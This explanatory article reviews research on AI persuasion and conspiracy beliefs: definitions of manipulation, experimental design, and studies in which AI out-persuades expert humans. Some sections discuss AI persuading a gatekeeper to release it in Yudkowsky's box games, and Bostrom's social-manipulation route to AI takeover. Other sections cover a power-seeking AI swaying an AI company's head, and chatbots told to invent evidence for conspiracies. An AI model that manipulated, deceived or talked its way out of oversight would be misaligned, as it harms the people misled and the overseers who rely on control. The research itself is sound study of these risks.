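# Superhuman persuasion and AI-generated conspiracy theories

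## How persuasion and conspiracy beliefs are defined and measured

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do more effectively than humans can. This matters now because conversational AI systems can argue for almost any position, at length and at little cost, with very many people at once. Much of the research on their persuasive power concerns conspiracy theories. In a 2021 poll that the philosopher Quassim Cassam (2023) cites in *Conspiracy Theories*, 17% of Americans endorsed the central claims of QAnon, a theory about a secret cabal of senior Democrats and Hollywood stars who abuse children. Another 37% were unsure whether those claims were completely false. An AI system that could persuade much of this unsure group to endorse the claims would be a serious political force. Whether any system can do this depends heavily on how researchers define and measure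 persuasion.

### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, add the condition that the person could, at least in theory, resist it. This definition covers both honest argument and underhand pressure. To tell them apart, suppose that a man wants his neighbour to believe that a childhood vaccine is unsafe and to refuse it for her son.

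A man trying to influence a mother's decision about a vaccine might show her published trial results, point out how often a serious side effect occurred, and leave her to weigh that against the danger of the disease. This is rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if they survive her scrutiny. He might instead send her pictures of sick infants late at night and tell her that a good mother would never take the chance. This is manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and he can do it through fear and guilt even if everything he sends is true. If he invents a study in which the vaccine caused seizures, he deceives her, because he deliberately causes a false belief.

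If the man were her employer and threatened to fire her if the boy got the vaccine, that would be coercion rather than persuasion, because she might give in while still thinking the vaccine was safe. Nudging changes how a choice is presented without changing the options. For example, a clinic manager who shared the man's doubts could redesign the consent form so that a blank box counts as a refusal.

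Philosophers disagree about how to draw several of these distinctions. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, while *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also describes the opposite view, that manipulation is a special case of deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes at least three rival accounts of manipulation: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure short of coercion. Each has trouble with some cases. For example, a popular version of the first account holds that manipulation is hidden influence, but a teenager can openly manipulate a parent into buying a new phone by nagging.

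Nudges are even harder to classify. A surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate will probably get more consent than one who mentions a 10% death rate, though the two figures carry the same information. The surgeon has to put it one way or the other, as defenders of nudging point out, but that doesn't make every choice acceptable. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but they still may not shove someone on purpose. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes an older scheme from bioethics that avoids the problem by counting everything between rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation, presumably including nudges.

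AI persuasion is also harder to define because persuasion among humans normally involves an intention to persuade, and many people doubt that a chatbot has intentions. In the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids*, the philosopher Robin McKenna attributes the intention to whoever deploys the technology. El-Sayed and colleagues instead define manipulative AI output by its likely effect on the reader's decision-making, whatever anyone intended.

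These distinctions are harder to apply to a transcript than to define. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. Measurements of belief change have the same problem, because honest arguments and manipulative tactics may both contribute to the result. For this reason, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls its measure of how far an AI system moved people "persuasive" efficacy, even though its subject is manipulation. Legitimate persuasion can also lead to harm, since someone can act reasonably on good but incomplete evidence and still do damage. This literature therefore separates process harm from outcome harm.

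### What counts as a conspiracy theory

A conspiracy theory is a claim, contrary to the accepted account of events, that people secretly coordinated to bring about an outcome of public interest. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, and most of its elements are widely shared. In *How conspiracy theories are defined*, Nefes, Martínez Escobar and González-Albo (2026) collected 107 academic definitions and found that 84% included intention, 75% a group acting together, and 72% secrecy.

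Only 18% required that the theory contradict an official account, but that condition excludes explanations that people don't normally call conspiracy theories. Under the most minimal definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, an explanation of a surprise party counts as a conspiracy theory, and so does the 9/11 Commission's finding that a small group of al-Qaeda terrorists plotted the attacks.

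A conspiracy theory can be true under the definition. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) describes several real conspiracies that insiders later exposed. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing African-American men with syphilis in Alabama, and it continued to withhold penicillin from them after doctors knew, in the 1940s, that the drug cured the disease. Peter Buxtun exposed the study in 1972. In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was spying on internet users on an enormous scale. Anyone who had alleged either thing a few years earlier would have held a true conspiracy theory. The definition in *Some problems with particularism* depends on what the relevant authorities accept at the time, so under that definition the claim about the NSA is no longer a conspiracy theory.

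Cassam thinks a neutral definition is a mistake. In Cassam's account, the theories that people actually call conspiracy theories are speculative, amateurish and "self-sealing", meaning that believers reinterpret any evidence against the theory as the conspirators' own work. Theories with those features are unlikely to be true, and some, like the forged *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, are propaganda that nobody should treat as possibly true. This is a fair description of the best-known examples, but for an experiment it is better to keep the definition neutral and then check how many of the theories are false. Costello and colleagues did this with an AI fact-checker that could search the web. It rated 91% of their participants' theories as false, 2% as true and the rest in between.

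### How a persuasion experiment works

The persuader in these experiments is a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to produce plausible continuations of the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training in conversation. Whoever sets up a chatbot can give it a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user does not normally see. Costello and colleagues used the system prompt to tell the model to argue either for a conspiracy theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). In three of their four studies, the prompt also permitted the model to invent evidence. A model may refuse such a prompt, or even argue the other side, because of its guardrails, the training and filters meant to stop it from complying with harmful requests. Researchers therefore have to check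 that the model followed the prompt before they interpret the results.

Participants in these experiments rate their belief in a claim before talking to a chatbot. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, they were asked to "indicate your level of confidence that this statement is true" on a scale from 0% to 100%. Costello and colleagues first had each participant name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model restated it in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75 continued, and they were randomly assigned to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages, though most sent four or five, and the typical conversation lasted five to ten minutes. They then rated the same sentence again.

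Random assignment allows a causal conclusion because it makes the groups similar, apart from chance differences. Committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many ways besides their opinion of the moon landing, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the conversation. Because the participants were all unsure, however, the results provide little evidence about how easily a chatbot could convert a firm sceptic.

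In an invented example of how a persuasive effect is measured from ratings, three people rate the claim that a vaccine is unsafe at 40, 50 and 60. After talking with a chatbot that argues for the claim, they rate it at 55, 58 and 67. Three people in a control group rate it at 45, 50 and 55 before talking with the chatbot about something unrelated, and at 46, 53 and 57 afterward.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
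|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for the claim | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Control | 50 | 52 | +2 |

The control group drifted up by 2 points without any persuasion, perhaps because the first question had set people thinking. The persuasive effect is the remainder:

(60 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 8 points.

An average shift of 8 points could come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving a long way, so it does not mean that 8% of people changed their minds. Points and percentages are also easy to confuse, since a rise from 50 to 60 is 10 points but a 20% increase, and papers sometimes report both.

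Studies measure persuasion against different baselines. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a set of experiments with 76,977 British adults, compared final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, so their figures measure the AI's effect beyond that of one-sided written information. Costello and colleagues had no control group and compared each person's final rating with their own earlier one, because control participants in previous studies had barely moved. That is reasonable, but any upward drift in ratings would inflate the apparent effect of arguing for a claim and reduce that of arguing against it. With the 2-point drift from the example and a true effect of 8 points in both directions, the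 apparent effects would be 10 points and 6 points respectively.

Averages from a sample also carry chance error, which researchers express as a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving the model information about the user added 0.43 points to its persuasive effect, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, so the gain was tiny but very probably real. Among models fine-tuned by their commercial developers, a tenfold increase in training computation added an estimated 0.32 points, but the interval ran from −1.18 to 1.85, so the data fit a loss of one point about as well as a gain of more than one.

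Confidence intervals don't protect against researchers trying many analyses and reporting the most striking. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers file a dated record of their main question, their rules for excluding participants and their planned analysis before collecting data. Costello and colleagues preregistered three of their four studies. They did not preregister the study in which they told the model to use only accurate information, and they label all of that study's results exploratory.

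Demand effects, in which participants say what they think the researchers want to hear, are harder to rule out. Someone who has just heard a chatbot argue one side for five minutes, and then sees the same slider again, can easily guess what the study is testing. Costello and colleagues answer that earlier research found little sign of demand effects in online experiments. They add that promoting a conspiracy theory raised participants' belief in it but had much less effect on their willingness to post in its favour, whereas a wish to please should have raised both. The second argument is somewhat convincing, though moving a slider to please a researcher takes less effort than writing a post. Akbulut and colleagues instead ask participants to commit money based on their final view.

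### How far people usually move

Any claim about AI persuasion has to be judged against human persuaders, who set a fairly low standard. Bai and colleagues, a Stanford team whose 2023 study McKenna quotes, write that the "effects of persuasive efforts by political campaigns are typically small or null". Campaigns face audiences who already have loyalties and who decide for themselves whether to be persuaded. McKenna reads the evidence as showing that attitudes can change measurably, but usually by small amounts.

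Attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories had a similar record before chatbots. *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, a 2016 experiment with about 700 participants, tested recordings that took a rational, ridiculing or empathetic approach. The rational recording reduced conspiracy belief by 0.13 standard deviations and the ridiculing one by 0.11, while the empathetic one had no reliable effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average.) *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* is a 2023 review in which about half of the interventions tried to put people in a more analytical or resistant frame of mind. Most of these had a statistically significant effect, though it was usually small.

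Comparing such figures with recent AI results requires care. Costello and colleagues report that a chatbot arguing against a conspiracy theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, or 1.06 standard deviations. In standard deviations, that is about eight times the effect of the rational recording. The chatbot may well have been far more effective, but this ratio is a poor guide to how much more, because the study admitted only people with ratings between 25 and 75. A narrow spread of starting points makes any shift look bigger in standard deviations.

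The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that mass persuasion is weak because people are much less gullible than is commonly assumed. In McKenna's summary, humans evolved "epistemic vigilance", a habit of looking for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or does not have the listener's interests at heart. Without it, liars could easily have exploited them. People do still get tricked, but on this view propaganda and advertising achieve little because audiences discount them. Costello and colleagues draw on the related finding that strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones.

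McKenna infers that AI may never become much more persuasive than humans, since the limit could lie in the listener. This goes further than the evidence. A chatbot can answer a reader's particular doubts as they arise, which an advertisement or leaflet cannot do. The studies McKenna surveys also used models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, which newer systems have since surpassed. However, experiments overstate how persuasive chatbots would be in a real campaign, because participants are paid to sit through arguments that most voters would ignore.

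## What superhuman persuasion would mean

People mean at least four things by "superhuman persuasion". The weakest is that an AI system persuades better than an average person at the same task. A stricter meaning is that it beats the best human experts, as chess programs beat grandmasters. Other writers mean an ability strong enough to move most people to beliefs or actions against their own interests. Finally, a system could be no better than a person in any single conversation but have a superhuman effect in total, because it is cheap to run and can talk to a million people at once.

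Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems were more persuasive in text conversations than both average people (crowd workers) and experts (champion debaters and professional canvassers). Clark (2026) covered that result in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462* under the headline "Superpersuasion". Others use the same word for something much closer to mind control. The scale in *Levels of superpersuasion*, an online essay, runs from a chatbot less convincing than a good salesman to a strange noise that makes the listener pick up an axe and start swinging it. A claim that AI has achieved superpersuasion is therefore unclear unless it specifies which ability is meant.

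### Three hard cases

AI persuasion could be alarming without being superhuman, and different cases could be superhuman in different ways. One AI system might lead a cult whose fifty followers give up their savings and families for it. Another might phone strangers, pose as their bank and talk one in a hundred into transferring their money. A chatbot might hold one conversation with each of a million people and raise their belief in a false claim by two points on average.

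| What the AI does | Better than an average person? | Better than the best experts? | Overpowering? | Superhuman in total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads a cult of fifty | Yes | No, it only equals them | No | No |
| Defrauds one stranger in a hundred | Yes | Only if the best fraudsters do worse with the same people | No | Only if it makes far more calls than a human gang could |
| Moves a million people by two points | Probably not | No | No | Yes, compared with any one person |

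Nearly everyone who meets a cult leader walks away, and the cult consists of the few who stayed. The followers may act drastically against their own interests, but that doesn't show that the leader is overpowering. To count as overpowering, a persuader would have to convert most of a group that someone else had picked at random.

A fair comparison between an AI and human experts at persuasion has to give both the same targets. A fraudster who buys a list of lonely widowers will do better than one who dials at random, even if the second is the better liar. Scale matters too, since a fraudster who succeeds once in every hundred calls would have 10,000 victims after a million calls.

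The chatbot moves people by two points per conversation, less than half of what the untrained crowd workers achieved in the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. But suppose that a good canvasser moves people by five points each and has 20 conversations a day. At 100 points a day, the canvasser would need 20,000 working days, or about 80 years, to match the chatbot's total of two million points. A campaign with 80 such canvassers could do it in one year, however, and a television advertisement might do it in a week. Anyone who claims that AI is superhuman in total therefore has to specify whether they mean more than one person could do or more than an organisation could. Adding up points also treats twenty people who each move by two points as equal to one person who moves by forty, although only the person who moves by forty is likely to act on the change.

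### Where the idea comes from

The idea of an overpowering AI persuader owes much to two games played in 2002. Some people had proposed keeping a dangerous AI on a sealed computer that could communicate only by text with a human gatekeeper. Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, replied that a mind far more intelligent than a human would talk the gatekeeper into releasing it. Skeptics insisted that they could just say no. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI against them in a private chat of at least two hours, and to pay them $10 or $20 if they did not release it. In both games, the gatekeeper released the AI.

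Yudkowsky wrote down the rules only after the second game, but says he followed the AI player's half of them in both. The AI player could promise anything within the fiction, including a cure for cancer, but could not use real bribes or threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release did not count. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) describes three more games, played for higher stakes after people had begun offering thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, bringing his total to three wins in five games.

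Nobody else can judge how he won, because both players promised to keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A gatekeeper might have given in for reasons outside the fiction, for example to make other people take the danger seriously, and no gatekeeper believed that typing the words would release a real AI. *Levels of superpersuasion* adds that real prisoners rarely talk their way out of prison. The games do count against the claim that someone who has resolved to say no can't be persuaded. But they provide very little evidence about how often persuasion would succeed with something real at stake. Yudkowsky won less often as the stakes rose, though five games are far too few to establish a trend.

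According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. Others include hacking and long-term strategy. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control and win support for its plans. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. By this standard, an AI would have to out-persuade every government, church and advertising agency put together, which is much harder than beating the world's best debater.

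The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom's readers tend to imagine that a superintelligence would be to humans what humans are to mice. Davis asks whether the relationship might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a far bigger brain but can't make a mouse do anything in particular.

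Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, brought the phrase to a much wider audience in October 2023. In a post that the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, he predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. He did not say which humans it would surpass, or at what. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he worried about how many people would use an AI rather than how skilled it was at persuasion. If the whole world talks to one model, he said, it might subtly convince people of something that nobody had intended. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, was less worried, saying that as a professor, "I find people pretty hard to persuade".

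### Attempts at an exact definition

Two months after Altman's post, OpenAI tried to define the danger more precisely. In its Preparedness Framework, a plan for tracking catastrophic risks from its models, OpenAI (2023) measured persuasive ability by the kind of human persuasion that a model could supply at almost no cost. It set four levels:

- **Low:** The model is about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
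- **Medium:** It matches typical human content, such as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- **High:** It matches a "country-wide change agent", presumably someone like a national political leader.
- **Critical:** It can get nearly anybody to act on a belief that conflicts with their "natural interest".

OpenAI called the critical level a "superhuman persuasive threat" and a potential weapon for controlling nation-states. Its policy was to release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and to stop developing any model that remained critical despite them.

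OpenAI's critical level describes an overpowering ability to persuade, but OpenAI took scale into account even at the medium level. It compared a medium model to "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce", which could help scammers and political campaigns without being more persuasive than a person in any one conversation. No level corresponds to beating the best experts. A model that out-argues champion debaters by a few points is clearly above medium, but it is hard to say whether it is high, because the benchmark for that level is a national leader, whose influence comes largely from office, followers and airtime.

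The phrase "natural interest" is also unclear. A soldier who volunteers for a dangerous mission acts against an interest in staying alive, but perhaps for something the soldier values more. An evaluator would have to decide what is good for people before applying the threshold. OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative and later dropped persuasion from the framework.

Beth Barnes had proposed something easier to test in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). Researchers would warn people that they were about to talk to an AI that might lie and could show them fake videos, then let them talk to it for as long as they liked. The AI would count as highly persuasive if about half of them came away trusting it more than their other sources, and still did over the next few days. This test doesn't require a theory of anyone's interests. It also reflects how lasting influence might work in practice,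 since an AI that people keep consulting doesn't have to change their minds permanently in one conversation. Barnes gave a 15% chance that such a system would arrive at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and called this and her other estimates "very made-up numbers".

### The argument from the best human persuaders

People who expect AI to become an overpowering persuader often reason from the most persuasive humans:

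1. A few humans are extraordinarily persuasive.
2. Different people yield to different persuaders, so most people would yield to somebody.
3. An AI system could learn all of these persuaders' skills and choose the right one for each listener.
4. Therefore, an AI system could persuade most people, which no single human can do.

Combining the skills of many persuaders would help more if they win over different people. Suppose ten great persuaders can each persuade 5% of the people they talk to. If each persuades a different 5%, an AI with all their skills could persuade half the people it talks to. If being persuaded by one is independent of being persuaded by another, the figure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the same 5% fall for all ten, the AI would do no better than a single persuader. The AI would also have to choose the right approach for each person at the start, because a failed pitch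 puts people on their guard.

Most of the evidence that some humans are extraordinarily persuasive comes from famous stories, which are a biased sample. If 1,000 would-be prophets with no special talent each need ten lucky breaks in a row, with even odds each time, about one of them will get all ten and look like a genius. *Levels of superpersuasion* gives the example of Rasputin, the mystic who gained influence over the last Tsar and Tsarina of Russia. They believed that he could heal their haemophiliac son, and the Tsarina was foreign-born and isolated at court. Other people who met him were not won over, and some of them murdered him.

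Luck can't be the whole explanation, though. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay from an online forum, points out that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Such open ambition is rare but common among dictators, so it probably helped. This inference is reasonable, but it supports determination and political skill as explanations at least as much as a gift for changing minds. Experiments that compare individual persuaders suggest a smaller range of talent. The most persuasive human whom Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested had about twice the effect of the average crowd worker. But a short text chat with a stranger doesn't give anyone the chance to do what a cult leader does over months.

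The evolved vigilance that Mercier describes is a reason to doubt that most people would yield to some persuader. Barnes also reasons from evolution, and expects few easy ways to change what people do through short conversations with someone they don't trust. She also mentions MKUltra, a secret American programme that sought extreme methods of manipulation and had little success, though she doubts it was well run. A commenter on the *Slightly-Super* essay argues that evolution selected people far more heavily for persuasion than for proving theorems, so machines may have much less room to surpass people at persuasion than at mathematics.

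However, evolved caution works best against strangers. People listen to their friends and spouses, who probably influence them much more than any advertisement does. Barnes argues that the main limit on persuasion today is the number of hours humans can spend talking one to one. An AI companion or assistant would not have that limit. After some months, it could affect a person's opinions as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would, even if it had no skills that humans lack.

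It is also unclear how much tailoring an argument to the listener would help. *Levels of superpersuasion* suggests that advertisers and religions already tailor their arguments to broad groups, and that tailoring to each individual might add little over tailoring to about a hundred types of people. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues are consistent with this, since personal information about the user added less than half a point to the model's effect. But those experiments tested opinions on political issues, and tailoring may matter more to a fraudster, who needs to know whether the target is lonely, greedy or afraid of the police.

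A program needs practice and feedback to learn all the persuaders' skills. It can learn mathematics by checking millions of proofs on its own, but it needs people to practice persuasion. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with people paid $20 an hour, so a rich company could collect plenty of data. Getting good data is harder. The company could ask people what they believed immediately afterward, but they might not mean what they said or might change their minds within days. Follow-up surveys could detect this, but they take much longer and lose some participants. AI systems have still overtaken experts in short text conversations. The lack of feedback should matter more for slow and drastic changes, such as recruiting someone into a cult.

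Some of the skills may not transfer to a machine. Another commenter on the *Slightly-Super* essay notes that Charles Manson, whose followers committed several murders in 1969, controlled them with drugs and power games as well as words. A mother can get her son to send flowers on Mother's Day because she is his mother and he will have to face her afterward. If a chatbot used the same words, he could close the laptop. An AI might pretend to be human or recruit humans to act for it, but then it would need to maintain the disguise or keep control of its helpers.

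### Persuading, trading and threatening

Even a complete collection of human skills might include a lot that isn't persuasion. *Levels of superpersuasion* observes that people often get what they want from others by giving them something in return. An employer pays wages, and a car salesman can offer a ride in a nice car. If most influence works this way, an AI would need something to offer, because intelligence alone would not give it much influence.

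McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, says persuasion aims to change attitudes, whereas a threat can work without changing them. An AI that had stolen someone's private messages could probably blackmail them, but so could any human thief with the same messages. If this counted as superhuman persuasion, we would mostly be measuring how good the AI was at stealing. Yudkowsky excluded real bribes and threats from his games for the same reason, though he admitted they would be "creative solutions".

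The boundary is less clear when the offer or threat is false. If a caller has no compromising photographs but convinces the victim otherwise, the victim complies because of a false belief, and producing that belief takes skill. Useful service can also turn into influence. Someone who gets excellent advice about work and health from an AI for a year may then trust it on questions where they can't check the answer. Whether the cause was an argument, a bribe or a year of good advice hardly matters to someone worried about what AI could get people to do, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to find out whether AI can make people believe false things.

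### Why a slight advantage could be enough

None of these objections rules out an AI that is somewhat more persuasive than the best humans, and *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that this would be dangerous enough. Dictators have taken over countries with merely human abilities. An AI that wanted power could advise several ambitious people and then put its effort behind whichever made progress. It would not need to convert most of the population or predict which of them would succeed.

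The essay began as a reply to a friend who thought societies would resist, because people notice when something strange is going on and push back, whereas software stays vulnerable until someone fixes it. The essay answers that revolutions happen anyway, and that a clever enough adviser could wait for a crisis or help to cause one. This is plausible, but the dictators also had parties, police and armies, so their success is weak evidence for the power of words. The essay also makes its own case harder by conceding that adults are difficult to convert and that religions have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest and adoption by rulers.

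More worryingly, the AI might only have to persuade a few people in the right positions. The essay's example is the head of an AI company, who already expects good things from the technology and whose models write code that runs almost everywhere. One success might be enough, whatever the average effect on the public. The obvious protection is to require several people to agree. If an AI had a 30% chance of persuading each member of a three-person committee, and their decisions were independent, it would have less than a 3% chance of persuading all three. But colleagues talk to each other, and the first one convinced could help convince the rest. Yudkowsky suggested a version of his game with a committee of gatekeepers, but said he did not have time to play it.

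## AI systems compared with expert human persuaders

Until 2026, most studies comparing AI and human persuaders used ordinary people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to steer quiz-takers towards particular answers. Quiz-takers chose the answer the persuader wanted 59.9% of the time with a human and 67.5% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. However, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies in which AI and humans were about equally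 persuasive on average.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, tested AI against much stronger opponents. Their four preregistered experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They released the paper in June 2026 and revised it in November, changing the title, adding a follow-up survey and updating some figures. The AI's reported lead over professionals in raising donations rose from 10.8 to 14.7 points.

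### The contest with experts

The first three experiments were about politics. Participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, rated their agreement with one of ten stances on UK policy. Each then exchanged typed messages with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed something non-political. The conversations ran for up to ten turns and usually lasted about 14 minutes, after which participants rated the stance again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to rely on facts and evidence.

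The weakest human persuaders were 132 ordinary Prolific workers. To find better amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants over three weeks, and 87 of the top performers went on to the main experiment. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the stances by voting for the ones they expected to argue best. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In every group except the ordinary workers, the top four persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI.

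| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | Three weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
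| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | Another 8 hours of research and 8 of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points, well above that of every human group. Professional canvassers did no better than the winners of a three-week online tournament, and people with years of competitive debating experience did about one point better.

A few people could be far more persuasive than the average, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9 in the first two experiments. The method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average, because someone who holds only ten or twenty conversations can score very high by luck. Without that adjustment, three persuaders scored significantly above the AI, but luck alone would have put about 16 there if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.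 The researchers could still have missed a rare, exceptionally persuasive person, since they tested only 275 people in the first two experiments.

Next they tried to help the debaters catch up. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written instead. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have done nothing. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they went from 6.0 points behind to 4.1 points behind. (The 4.6 in the table compares them with the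 AI's average over all three experiments.)

Slowing the AI down did close the gap. The AI normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In a separate condition, the researchers delayed the AI's replies by 92 seconds on average and told it to write messages of the debaters' length. The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day:

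target = (debaters' average − share collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected).

If the debaters averaged 50 words and a model averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations, its new target would be (50 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 40 words, which would bring its final average to 50. Under these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

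The rules may have slowed the humans more than real work would. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to block AI-written text, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send a page of facts almost as fast as a chatbot. That worker would probably lose by less than the debaters did, though nobody has measured the difference.

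### Donations, and what remained months later

People can agree with a policy stance without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. The researchers instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

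Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that gifts of a fraction of a pound may not predict real donations. The objection is fair because AppcoUK's figures work out at about £36 per donor, and someone who gives away 21 pence of an unexpected bonus might refuse to give £36 from their bank account. Real canvassers also have to stop people who would rather keep walking, a skill they didn't need in the experiment because it supplied the listeners. The result still shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond changing slider ratings on a screen.

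In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone to a follow-up survey, which they had not preregistered. For the political experiments, 2,782 people re-rated the stances they had discussed 5 to 10 months earlier. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. In the donation experiment, people received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

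About a seventh of the AI's effect therefore survived. In the earlier experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so the effect seems to keep fading well beyond the first few weeks. The researchers argue that an effect lasting for months can't come merely from participants telling them what they wanted to hear. That argument is convincing for the two points that remained, but the 11 points that disappeared are harder to interpret. People may have forgotten the arguments or heard better ones from the other side, or some may never have changed their minds as much as they reported.

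### Why the AI won

The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. They argue that people change their views more when they hear more such claims, and that the AI can make more of them because it writes so much faster than anyone can type.

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues. They gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies, such as storytelling, appealing to the listener's moral values, or providing information. The information strategy produced the most claims and persuaded people most. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models trained by commercial developers.

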